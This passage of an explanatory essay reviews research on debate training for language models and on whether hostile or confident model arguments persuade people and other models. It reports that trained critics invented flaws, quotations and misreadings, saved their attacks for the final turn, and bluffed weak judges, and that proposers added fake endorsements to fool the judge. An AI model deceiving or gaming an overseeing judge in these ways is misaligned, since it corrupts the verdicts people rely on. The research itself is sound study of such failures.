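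The critic also learned to delay its attack. In its first reply it said the solution appeared correct, then in its closing turn it called the same solution incorrect. This exploited the last-mover advantage, because the proposer had no turn left to respond. With the Qwen judge, rejections of correct solutions also rose, but more slowly and by less.

Even so, the proposers' accuracy on unseen problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, proposers trained in debates finished between those trained without an opponent and those trained on the answer key.

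A proposer can still learn when the judge rejects most of its correct answers, because this kind of training compares attempts with one another. The researchers ran eight debates for each question, and the algorithm scored each solution by how far its reward exceeded the average of the eight. As an invented example, suppose the critic is so effective that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If four attempts are correct and four are wrong, the average acceptance rate is 12.5%. Correct solutions are still accepted at a rate 7.5 percentage points above that average, and wrong ones at a rate 7.5 points below it, so training favours correct answers. The training signal would vanish only if the judge rejected correct and wrong solutions equally often.

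The accuracy advantage of debate is tentative, because these results come from one random seed and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts. The finding about attacks on correct answers looks more robust, because the attacks developed with both judges.

### Debate training at Google DeepMind

A larger experiment turned out better for the judge, although the critic picked up similar habits. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes instead of doing the task better. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a language model gives the score.

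They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It could solve about 67% of the problems by itself, slightly more than the debaters at the start of training, but they soon overtook it. One network learned both roles under different prompts, and it could reason privately before writing the text that the judge and opponent would see. The judge voted eight times on each debate. If r is the share of votes for the proposer, then

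proposer's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

so a 6–2 vote gives the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers subtracted a penalty if a critique or rebuttal went over its word limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. They also trained a proposer on the answer key, to estimate the best result they could hope for. In the main runs with a judge, they used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

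| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdicts after a debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has a higher peak than training without an opponent. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also did only one run with the answer key.

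With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, but without one it fell. This matters more than the 2-point gain because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is safer.

The judge also stayed reliable for much longer when it heard a critic. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares verdicts with the truth:

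MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepted, TN the wrong ones it rejected, FP the wrong ones it accepted and FN the correct ones it rejected. An MCC of 1 means perfect judgment, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of them and 10 of the 30 wrong ones scores 0.63. If the proposer learns to fool the judge, so that it accepts 68 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, the score falls to 0.25. If the critic learns to fool it, so that it accepts only 30 correct solutions and 2 wrong ones, the score falls to 0.36. A stable MCC is evidence that neither side has learned to fool the judge.

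A model can learn to bluster even without an opponent. In the runs with no critic, the proposer learned to add made-up endorsements to its solutions, in the voice of the judge or an absent critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. On a problem about the number of orders in which a secretary might type some letters, the proposer missed many of the possibilities but wrote that its opponent could find no flaws and that this was an easy win. The judge accepted the wrong answer.

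*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a wider gap between approval and accuracy. A small Qwen model trained on its own verdicts about its answers to school-level word problems. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The pressure to mislead therefore seems to come from rewarding a model for the approval of a fallible judge. Adding an opponent changes the form of this pressure, because a proposer gains by overstating the merits of its own solution and a critic gains by disparaging someone else's.

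Training debaters to win can help the judge rather than mislead it. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that language-model judges answered questions about long texts more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy.

### Word limits, weak judges and the critic's tone

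The DeepMind critic behaved differently depending on how much it could write and how well the judge could check it.

| Set-up | What the debaters learned to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard judge, word limit | The critic points out real gaps or quibbles about the wording of the problem, and rarely concedes | Quibbles win some votes but seldom a majority |
| Standard judge, highest limit (150 words) | The critic becomes more aggressive, with bold type and emphatic language | The critic occasionally dominates, but the proposer's accuracy holds |
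| Standard judge, no limit (early trials) | The critic writes longer and longer critiques | The critic wins almost every debate |
| Weakened judge | The critic bluffs, invents quotations from the solution and falsely claims that the proposer misread the problem, with bold type and capitals | The critic easily sways the judge |
| Weakened judge, with a rebuttal | The critic bluffs as before, and the proposer answers with bold type, capitals and accusations | The judge is more reliable than without the rebuttal |

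The weakened judge was the same Flash Lite model with its private reasoning switched off and its visible response limited to fewer than 50 words, which left it little chance of solving the problems itself. Its reduced ability to check claims probably led to the bluffing, since an invented quotation only works on a judge that doesn't compare it with the solution.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe the tone more vividly in a post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They write that the critic demanded a verdict against the proposer because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They also report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in the early trials without a word limit.

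False attacks could be fairly calm, too. In one published debate, the proposer correctly found the values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic said the answer was wrong and alleged a contradiction in how the proposer had treated a first term of zero. This complaint had no bearing on the answer, and the standard judge worked through the algebra and upheld the solution. In another debate, the critic alleged no error and only urged the weakened judge to examine some calculus carefully. The proposer accused the critic of misrepresenting its argument and called the critique baseless.

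The critics were also useful. Late in training, in a debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer claimed a minimum at a value the variables could never reach. The critic identified that mistake, and the judge correctly rejected the solution.

The evidence about tone is qualitative in both experiments. Wells and colleagues read transcripts by hand, and Kenton and colleagues used a partly automated analysis. Neither team reports how often critics used hostile language or compares the same critiques with and without it, so it is unclear how many votes critics gained by writing in capitals. Some of the effect could come from LLM judges' preference for formatting, which Soumik measured. The evidence that critics stopped conceding and invented flaws is stronger, because in mathematics a reader can check whether an alleged error exists.

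Both experiments also used only mathematics, where a judge can at least try to work out the answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective domains an LLM judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments.

### Critics with honest instructions

Kenton and colleagues gave their critics one of two prompts. The first told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" whose primary duty was to the truth. The critic had to confirm correct solutions, raise only errors that changed the answer and never mislead the judge. The second asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If the critic found no error, it had to point the judge to the part that most needed checking, without suggesting that the solution was correct. After training, critics with either prompt showed the same adversarial, nitpicking behaviour.

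Neither prompt asked for scorn or permitted lying, so the second was not fully an aggressive persona. Only one of the four debate runs that the researchers pooled for their main results used it, so the comparison rests on fairly little evidence. But the evidence that the honest prompt failed doesn't depend on that comparison. Critics told to confirm correct solutions conceded often early in training and rarely by the end. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the debaters' system prompts also included a note about seeking the truth, and the critic still learned to condemn everything.

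As the role-play account holds, a prompt can select a character in a model that is no longer training. But in these experiments, the prompt determined only how the critic behaved at the start of training, and the reward determined how it behaved by the end.

The reward could also lead debaters towards correct answers. Kenton and colleagues told some proposers to give a wrong answer and disguise the mistake. At first the proposers obeyed, though some clumsily mentioned the instruction. Later in training they ignored it, solved the problems normally and reached about the same peak accuracy as proposers with ordinary prompts. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

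The exception was a critic instructed to bring about the wrong verdict, which argued before the weakened judge. It was told to defend the proposer when the solution was wrong and to invent a fatal flaw when it was correct. A successful defence lost the critic votes, but the reward favoured inventing flaws, so training did not stop it from making up arithmetic errors and other faults. The judge became less reliable than with an ordinary critic, although the proposer reached roughly the same peak accuracy. The researchers tried this critic only with the weakened judge. With a judge that could check the arithmetic, the critic might not have been rewarded for its inventions.

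### Why a losing attack still pays

A critic can earn reward from a spurious attack even if it loses the debate. In an invented example, if the solution is correct and the critic concedes, all eight votes go to the proposer and the critic earns 0. If the critic makes up a flaw and wins two of the eight votes, it loses 6–2 but earns 0.25. Training reinforces whichever response earns more, so the critic gradually stops conceding. This matches the pattern Kenton and colleagues observed, in which quibbles earned fractional rewards and rarely won a majority.

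Rewarding the critic only when it wins a majority of the votes would weaken this incentive. If each vote independently has a 25% chance of going the critic's way, the critic would win at least five of the eight less than 3% of the time. But Kenton and colleagues averaged the votes to smooth the reward, so this change would also make it noisier for honest critics.

Another possibility is to penalise spurious attacks. Suppose that someone detects half of them, and that each detected attack costs the critic a penalty P on top of whatever votes it won. The expected reward from attacking a correct solution is then

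0.25 − 0.5 × P

Conceding scores higher only if this is below 0, so the penalty must exceed 0.5, twice what the attack gains. More generally, if spurious attacks win a share w of the votes and a share q of the attacks are detected, the penalty must exceed w ÷ q. If the gain stays the same but only one attack in ten is detected, the penalty must exceed 2.5. If detection also cancelled the votes the attack had won, a penalty above 0.25 would be enough in the original example.

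A large penalty also discourages honest criticism, because critics are often unsure and detection is imperfect. Suppose an attack on a wrong solution wins six of the eight votes, but one such attack in ten is mistakenly classed as spurious. With a penalty of 0.6, attacking earns an average of 0.69 if the solution is wrong and −0.05 if it is correct. If conceding earns 0 either way, the critic gains by attacking whenever it sees at least a 7% chance that the solution is wrong. With a penalty of 1, the averages fall to 0.65 and −0.25, and the threshold rises to 28%. A critic that saw a 20% chance of an error would then stay silent, and would let a wrong answer through one time in five.

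### Remedies and their costs

The evidence is strongest for word limits. Without a limit, the DeepMind critic dominated the game, whereas runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar training dynamics and peaks. A limit doesn't remove the incentive to attack, though, and at 150 words the critic was already using bold type and emphatic language. A limit can also prevent the critic from fully explaining a subtle error, so the judge may miss it.

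The judge may have deteriorated more in Wells and colleagues' experiment partly because debaters could write more. They were allowed up to 768 tokens at a time (roughly 500 words), several times the DeepMind limit. The Llama judge was also very weak. Kenton and colleagues instead emphasise that the Qwen debaters could already solve most of the MATH problems before training and so had little left to learn. Nobody has separated these explanations.

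Rebuttals have had mixed results. In the DeepMind experiment, a rebuttal gave the proposer the last word. With the weakened judge, it made the verdicts more reliable and raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. With the standard judge, it did not help in preliminary trials. The rebuttal also led the second debater to use capitals and accusations. In Wells and colleagues' longer format, the proposer had a rebuttal too, but the critic spoke after it and could save its attack for the end.

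Without debate training, rebuttals seem to make little difference. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdict on code and logic problems, and that most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening position. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same research, the critic could choose whether to agree with the proposer. It had no training that rewarded it for attacking, so there may have been fewer false claims for a rebuttal to correct.

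Wells and colleagues suggest simultaneous final statements to remove the last-mover advantage, though this is only a proposal so far. The critic couldn't tailor its closing attack to the proposer's last words. But it could still agree with the solution in its first reply and condemn it in its final statement, which the proposer wouldn't see in time to answer. Debates would probably also need a rule against new objections in final statements, and somebody would have to enforce it.

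Wells and colleagues also propose, but have not tested, a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. It is hard to decide who should rule on that claim. The proposer gains by calling every critique spurious, so its claim alone isn't enough evidence. If the same weak judge rules, the critic can try to fool the judge about the penalty just as it does about the solution, and the detection rate in the calculation above would fall as the critic improved. Wells and colleagues are unsure whether such patches would produce a robust game or just lead to subtler failures.

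When the correct answers are known, developers can reward the critic for being right instead of for winning. Kenton and colleagues tried this in two ways, with a fixed proposer. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect learned to do so reasonably well. Another, rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict, improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade.

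*MADA-RL* (2026) describes a reward that makes needless opposition costly. The critic sees answers from several other models, called generators, and gives its own. The main part of its training signal is

2 × (critic's correctness − generators' average correctness)

where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If all the generators are right, a critic that agrees scores 0 and one that talks itself into a wrong answer scores −2. If only a quarter of them are right, a correct critic scores 1.5. The critic therefore gains most by being right when the others are wrong. But this requires known answers, and the main reason for using debate is to supervise work for which nobody has them.

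Developers can also avoid training the opposing role. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), a model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, rules on the objection and answers again. Training never rewards the objection, so it doesn't directly reinforce deceptive attacks. This method also scores answers against a key. In the DeepMind experiment, debates with a critic that did not train were no better than having no opponent, or were worse, and the researchers concluded that the two debaters must train together. This is not settled, because optimising the critic added little in best-of-N experiments, which select among sampled arguments instead of training the debaters.

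Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that developers can tolerate a dishonest critic as long as the proposer ends up producing correct and well-behaved solutions. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who makes the strongest available case whatever the truth. After training, developers keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton still regard the critic's capital letters and exaggerated claims as judge hacking and want to reduce them.

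The network keeps what it learned as the critic even if the critic's text is discarded. In the DeepMind experiment, the proposer and the critic were the same network with different prompts, so the model a developer would deploy has also practised bluffing a judge. The reported results cover its mathematical accuracy but don't show whether it becomes more combative or less honest in ordinary conversation. Training the critic as a separate network would avoid this risk, but Kenton and colleagues note that this would double the memory needed.

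## Do hostile arguments from a model persuade people?

Emphatic critics won votes from weak model judges during debate training, but people may react differently. The most direct experiment on people so far suggests that sarcasm from a model worsens people's replies and has no detectable effect on their opinions. Other research on persuasive models offers only indirect evidence about hostility, because it compares models with people and does not control tone.

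### Sarcasm from an imaginary opponent

In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) analysed replies from 3,303 supporters of the main parties in the United States and the UK. Each participant picked a political issue that mattered to them and wrote their position and reasons as if for a social media post. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument, presented as another user's reply, and the participant responded to it.

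The researchers randomly varied four features of the counterargument. It opened with either explicit respect or ridicule, such as "Utter nonsense". It either named the writer's political party or left it out. It either cited factual evidence or expressed anger or sadness that anyone could hold such a view, without giving a reason. It ended by either offering further discussion or saying that compromise was unlikely. GPT-4 wrote each part from a separate prompt and the researchers joined the parts, so a mocking opening came with the same kind of evidence as a respectful one. This avoids the accidental changes that come with rewriting whole arguments.

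Three coders then classified the participants' replies. They counted a reply as high quality if it gave a reason clearly linked to the position or showed willingness to compromise, and if it contained no disrespect and no attack on a party.

| Change in the counterargument | Rise in the share of high-quality replies |
|---|---|
| Respect instead of ridicule | 9 points |
| Evidence instead of emotion | 6 points |
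| Openness to compromise instead of refusal | 5 points |
| No party named instead of a party named | 4 to 5 points |

Together, these changes roughly double the estimated share of high-quality replies, from 24% to 47%. Only about 300 people received exactly the best or worst combination. Among them, the share was 47% with the best and 29% with the worst, a rise of about 60%. Because these groups are small, the 18-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Gregory Eady says in the University of Copenhagen's *How we can improve online political debates* (2025) that the likelihood doubles, which is at the upper end of what the data support.

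Part of the 9-point effect of tone comes from the definition of quality. Ridicule drew more disrespectful replies, and a disrespectful reply can't count as high quality however well it is reasoned. The effect therefore doesn't show that people reason worse after being insulted. In an exploratory analysis, evidence and openness to compromise improved replies about as much after a sarcastic opening as after a respectful one.

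### Better replies, same opinions

None of the four features had a detectable effect on how strongly participants held their position or how certain they were of it. Participants who had been ridiculed did not become measurably more attached to their position either. Reply quality is a separate outcome from persuasion, since a person can answer a courteous critic with a careful defence of the view they already held.

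This is weaker evidence about tone than it may seem. About half of the participants received factual evidence and the rest received an expression of feeling with no argument, yet even this difference had no effect on their opinions. An experiment in which evidence didn't change opinions had little chance of detecting whether sarcasm helps or hurts. The participants had chosen issues they cared about, had just committed themselves in writing, and read only a few sentences from the other side. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that opinions on less deeply felt issues might change more.

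Everyone in the experiment also read a counterargument, so the experiment can't show whether counterarguments in general persuaded anyone. They did in a large study described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, where a single message written by a model shifted attitudes to policies by about 6 percentage points compared with a control group.

Ridicule did make participants see their opponent as less well informed, less open-minded and more extreme. They also rated the opponent's argument as weaker, whether it relied on evidence or emotion. The ridicule was randomly assigned, so readers marking down rude writers could explain at least part of the link that Wachsmuth and colleagues found between inappropriate language and poorly rated premises.

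Respect and evidence also made people more open to other views on the issue. The researchers measured this by asking participants whether there were valid reasons to disagree, whether opponents were less intelligent and whether opponents knew what they were talking about. This openness could matter in a longer debate, because someone who thinks the other side is stupid has little reason to keep listening. But participants replied only once, and tone didn't affect whether they clicked a link to learn more about the issue, which half of them did.

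A related experiment on civility had an AI system suggest wording to people discussing politics with each other. According to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions. When they did, people had a higher opinion of the conversation, and political opponents reported more respect for each other's right to disagree. These are again effects on the conversation rather than on anyone's position.

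### The persuasive models were not hostile ones

Models tend to argue politely with people unless asked to do otherwise. According to the 2024 survey, Palmer and Spirling found model-written arguments about American politics easier to read and more positive in tone than human ones. *I understand your perspective* (2026) found that model-written counterarguments consistently expressed trust in the person they addressed. Studies that find a model highly persuasive have therefore usually tested a civil one, and a hostile persona might be less persuasive.

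Expressed certainty is the best candidate for an "aggressive" ingredient in successful persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. A persuader chatted with them about every question and argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Some persuaders were people who were paid if they succeeded, and the others were Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%).

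The researchers did not vary tone. They asked Claude for a concise, casual style adapted to its partner's, then counted certain kinds of words in the chats. To estimate how much of Claude's lead each kind of word might account for, they used mediation analysis, which multiplies two quantities:

indirect effect = (how much more of the feature Claude used than people did) × (how much compliance rose with the feature)

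For maximizers (words such as "completely" and "totally"), this gives 0.15 × 10.4, or about 1.5 percentage points. When the researchers analysed five features of the text together, maximizers accounted for 1.4 points of a total lead of 7.9, or about 18%. Claude also used fewer hedges, such as "maybe", than people did, but hedging did not predict compliance. Its second factor was therefore close to zero, and the analysis does not support the idea that Claude won by hedging less.

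Even the 18% is uncertain, because the analysis counts words without regard to context, and the persuasion may come from some other habit that accompanies maximizers. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 adds to the doubt, because DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude, but quiz takers followed it about as often as they followed people.

More positive wording also predicted compliance in the Claude experiment. This is the closest thing in the data to a finding about hostility, and it suggests that friendliness helps. The causation could also run the other way, since a persuader may become curt with someone who is resisting.

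The experiment also suggests that confident false claims lose their effect. Claude's compliance rate started about 13 points above that of human persuaders, then fell by about one point per question, mostly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Among quiz takers who remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, compliance afterwards dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no such drop after the same experience with a human persuader, so stubbornness alone can't explain it. A combative debater that invents flaws may similarly become less persuasive once its audience notices one, though nobody in this experiment faced a hostile persuader.

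### Many claims, few superlatives

A larger set of experiments contradicts the idea that models are persuasive because of their certainty. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss UK policies with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The models beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

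The models in these conversations used fewer maximizers, hedges and boosters (words such as "deeply") than the human persuaders. Liu, Salvi and colleagues had found the reverse for maximizers. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the models' lead. The researchers again observed tone rather than varying it. They told every model to persuade by providing information, and had no hostile version for comparison.

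The researchers did vary how much a model could write and how fast. Without restrictions, the models averaged 294 words per message and answered in under a second. When the researchers limited them to about 55 words per message and a 92-second delay, similar to the debaters, the models lost 4.2 points and only tied with debaters who had practised against an AI. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well.

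This correlation is between group averages, and the restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together, so it doesn't prove that the number of claims made the difference. But it does suggest that a combative debater's success may not come from its tone. A scornful critic that raises twelve objections might persuade because of how many it raises. Under a strict word limit, scorn could even make the critic less persuasive, since insults take up space that could be used for more claims.

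Warmth doesn't seem to be the main reason the models succeeded either. Restricting the models lowered people's ratings of how strong the arguments were by about 12 points, and of how understood they felt by about 7. Human persuaders who reported relying on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, people rated the AI as more empathetic than professional fundraisers, and it raised about three times as much money relative to a control conversation. The researchers caution that such ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

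### Does "conflict" mean hostility?

Some older results appear to be about hostility because they use the word "conflict". According to *I understand your perspective*, Monti and colleagues found in 2022 that answering conflict with conflict in online arguments made people more likely to change their opinion. That would seem to favour a combative debater, at least against a combative opponent.

In *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2023), an early experiment with simulated debaters, one model played a climate change sceptic and another had a single chance to convince it, using an assigned strategy such as offering support, exerting power or expressing conflict. The paper defines conflict simply as "expressing contrasting views", so even the neutral correction in the jacket example ("The second discount applies to £64, not to £80") counts as conflict, as does almost any argument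 for an assigned side. A high or low score for the conflict strategy would therefore be weak evidence of whether scorn persuades.

The 2022 study also analysed arguments that people had chosen to write. A commenter who matches the style of the original post may be good at reading people, and could have been just as persuasive in a gentler tone. In the 2023 experiment, the sceptic was a model following instructions, so its final agreement is at best a prediction of how human readers would respond, particularly as models tend to concede in discussions anyway.

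### Opponents and onlookers

In a public debate, the audience decides who won, so a debater who humiliates an opponent may not care whether the opponent agrees. The experiments by Heide-Jørgensen, Liu, Salvi, Hackenburg and their colleagues all measured persuasion of the person in the conversation, so their results may not apply to people who only watch and haven't been insulted themselves.

The best recent study of onlookers is *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), which matched Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 six-turn Oxford-style debates. Five people read each anonymised debate, chose a winner and scored both sides on 11 dimensions of quality. The model won 51.2%, which is indistinguishable from an even split with 100 debates.

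Raters generally scored the model higher than the human debaters for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality. The study compared a model with people, not a hostile tone with a neutral one, and formality is not typical of a hostile speaker, so the results can't show how scorn would have affected the raters. The raters' opinions tended to shift towards the side they had named as the winner. Good debating may have persuaded them, or they may have picked the side they were already starting to favour.

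However, models don't always come across as confident. In *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans*, Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2025) ran six-player debates aimed at consensus, some with three people and three models. The people found the models less confident and less convincing than the other humans, although the models kept to the topic better. Studies that check whether a model adopted its persona should therefore also ask readers whether they perceived it.

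Research on human incivility suggests another reason to consider opponents and onlookers separately. Reviewing earlier work, Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues say that sarcasm, name-calling and mockery seem to harm debate, though researchers disagree. They also cite evidence that social media posts about the opposing political side attract more anger and engagement than posts about one's own. Engagement can bring an argument to more people, though engaging with a post doesn't mean agreeing with it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that pieces of online content differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each viewer.

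A hostile argument could thus be less persuasive and still change more minds. Suppose that a civil post reaches 10,000 people and persuades 2% of them, while a hostile version reaches 30,000 and persuades 1%:

civil post: 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 people

hostile post: 30,000 × 0.01 = 300 people

These numbers are invented. An experiment that shows each participant only one message can't detect this advantage. The advantage also wouldn't help a debater who faces a single, fixed judge, as in the debates that researchers propose for checking AI systems.

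### Certain or scornful

The critic in the jacket example could show certainty and scorn together or separately.

| | Calm | Scornful |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | "The price is definitely £57.60." | "The price is definitely £57.60, as any child could see." |
| Tentative | "The price may be £57.60, but I'd check it." | "The price may be £57.60, but who could tell from this mess?" |

The evidence that certainty persuades people is mixed. Maximizers accounted for a small part of Claude's success in the quiz, and other models later succeeded while using fewer of them than people did. There is no comparable evidence that hostility helps. Ridicule made opponents seem less informed and their arguments weaker, but it did not change opinions. I expect scorn to do more harm than good when a model argues with someone directly and its claims stay the same, but evidence about onlookers is missing and could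 change that conclusion for public debates.

A decisive experiment would use all four cells of the table and keep the number of claims, the evidence and the length equal across them. It would also need:

- a person who argues with the model over several turns, and others who only read the exchange
- issues people care about deeply and issues they don't, since strong opinions left little room for tone to matter in the Copenhagen study
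- ratings of agreement before and after, and a control group that discusses something else
- true and false conclusions in equal numbers, to show whether any gain in persuasion misleads people
- a follow-up some months later, because the models' effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months.

Testing whether hostility affects opponents and onlookers differently requires a large sample. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues calculated that 3,200 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. If half of the participants argue with the model and half only read, each estimate of hostility's effect comes from half as many people, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds the two variances, so detecting a 5-point difference between the effects takes about four times as many people, or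 12,800. Several onlookers can read the same debate, as Belluzzo and colleagues' raters did, which reduces the number of conversations needed. But five verdicts on one debate provide less information than five verdicts on separate debates, which offsets part of that reduction.

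## Do uncooperative debaters sway other models, and do the answers improve?

A model that resists changing its answer pulls other models towards that answer, but the group becomes more accurate only if the resistant model is right more often than the others. The best evidence comes from debates in which several models answer the same multiple-choice question and a vote settles the result. None of the experiments asked models to be scornful or insulting, so they test the effect of refusing to yield, not of a hostile tone.

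### Early prompts for disagreement

In 2023, researchers mostly wanted models to disagree more. Liang, He and colleagues observed in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) that a model asked to reflect on its own answer usually repeats it, even when the answer is wrong. They had two copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo argue "tit for tat", with a third copy as judge. They told the debaters that they need not fully agree, because the aim was to find the correct answer. They also told the second debater that it disagreed with the first.

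On 200 arithmetic questions with a tempting wrong answer, accuracy rose from 26% to 37%. One question was how many times a circle turns as it rolls around another with three times its radius. The answer is four, not the tempting three, because travelling around the larger circle adds a turn.

Liang and colleagues also varied how much disagreement the prompt demanded in debates over translations of ambiguous Chinese sentences. Some pressure to disagree helped, but telling the debaters that they "must disagree with each other on every point" did not give the best translations. Liang and colleagues suspect that such debates become more about winning than about finding the truth, though they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that a debater that always disagrees attacks right answers as often as wrong ones, so the mere fact that it objects doesn't help the judge tell them apart.

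Later that year, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, found that telling debaters to agree more often could improve accuracy. They added the instruction "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" and varied the percentage. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, this improved accuracy by about 15% for their version of Liang and colleagues' debate, and by about 5% for a system in which models simply exchange answers. They then ran the first system at 90% agreement on a larger set of medical questions. The extra agreement probably helped because the designated opponent rejected fewer correct answers.

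Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tried eight prompts ranging between a "peacemaker", which puts harmony ahead of accuracy, and a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and disagrees when it has grounds to. The worst teams usually consisted of very accommodating models. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two roles, but the evidence is weak. When two copies of Qwen3-32B debated commonsense questions, the best of 45 combinations scored 83.87%, compared with 83.62% for debate without persona prompts and 85.50% for a single copy with no debate. When Qwen debated Llama 3.3-70B on the same questions, the best pair was two troublemakers. Picking the best of so many combinations also exaggerates the benefit, because some will score well by chance.

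### The advantage of speaking first

Those experiments mostly varied how much the debaters disagreed, without distinguishing whether the debater who resisted was usually right or usually wrong. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) made that distinction in *When Order Matters* by grouping two copies of a weaker model with one stronger model. They used ten combinations of models, such as GPT-4o mini with Gemini 3 Flash, and 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks covering algebra, graduate-level science and many other subjects. The models responded in a fixed order for four rounds, and each received everything written before its turn. The group's answer was the majority of their final answers.

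To measure influence, Xu and colleagues first had each model answer every question alone. They then looked at the questions where the strong and weak models' solo answers differed and the group ended up with one of those two answers:

strong model's influence = questions where the group chose the strong model's solo answer ÷ all such questions

Suppose the question is the price of the jacket and, working alone, the strong model answers £57.60 and the weak model answers £56. If the group settles on £57.60, the strong model prevails. If it settles on £60, the question doesn't count. About 45% of the questions counted. The weak models' influence is 100% minus the strong model's.

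Without any personality prompts, the strong model's influence fell from 79.8% when it spoke first to 58.8% when it spoke last, and the group's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.4%. The drop in influence was smaller when the strong model's lead in solo accuracy was larger.

Only the first speaker answers without seeing anyone else's answer, so a strong model that speaks last may never state its own. In one debate, the question was what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the piece of metal that locks a wheel to a shaft. When answering alone, the strong model correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, it spoke after two weak models had chosen the thickness of the key, and it immediately agreed with them, so the correct answer never came up. Models' default tendency to agree makes it more likely that correct answers are lost this way.

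### What a less agreeable model changes

Xu and colleagues then kept the strong model in last place and used personality prompts to try to restore its influence. The low-agreeableness prompt set the other four Big Five traits to neutral and told the model to "directly challenge flaws in others' reasoning" and "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided". It included no instruction to be hostile or scornful, or to invent flaws. The high-agreeableness prompt told the model to accommodate others' reasoning and to favour compromise if a disagreement persisted.

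The strong model in the debate about the key kept its answer when given the low-agreeableness prompt. It replied that the thickness was "a consequence, not the initial determinant", and both weak models switched to the correct answer in the next round.

| Set-up | Strong model's influence | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model last, no personality prompts | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong model last and less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
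| Strong model last and more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Strong model last, weak models less agreeable | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Strong model last, weak models more agreeable | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Strong model last and less agreeable, weak models more agreeable | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Strong model first, no personality prompts | 79.8% | 68.8% |

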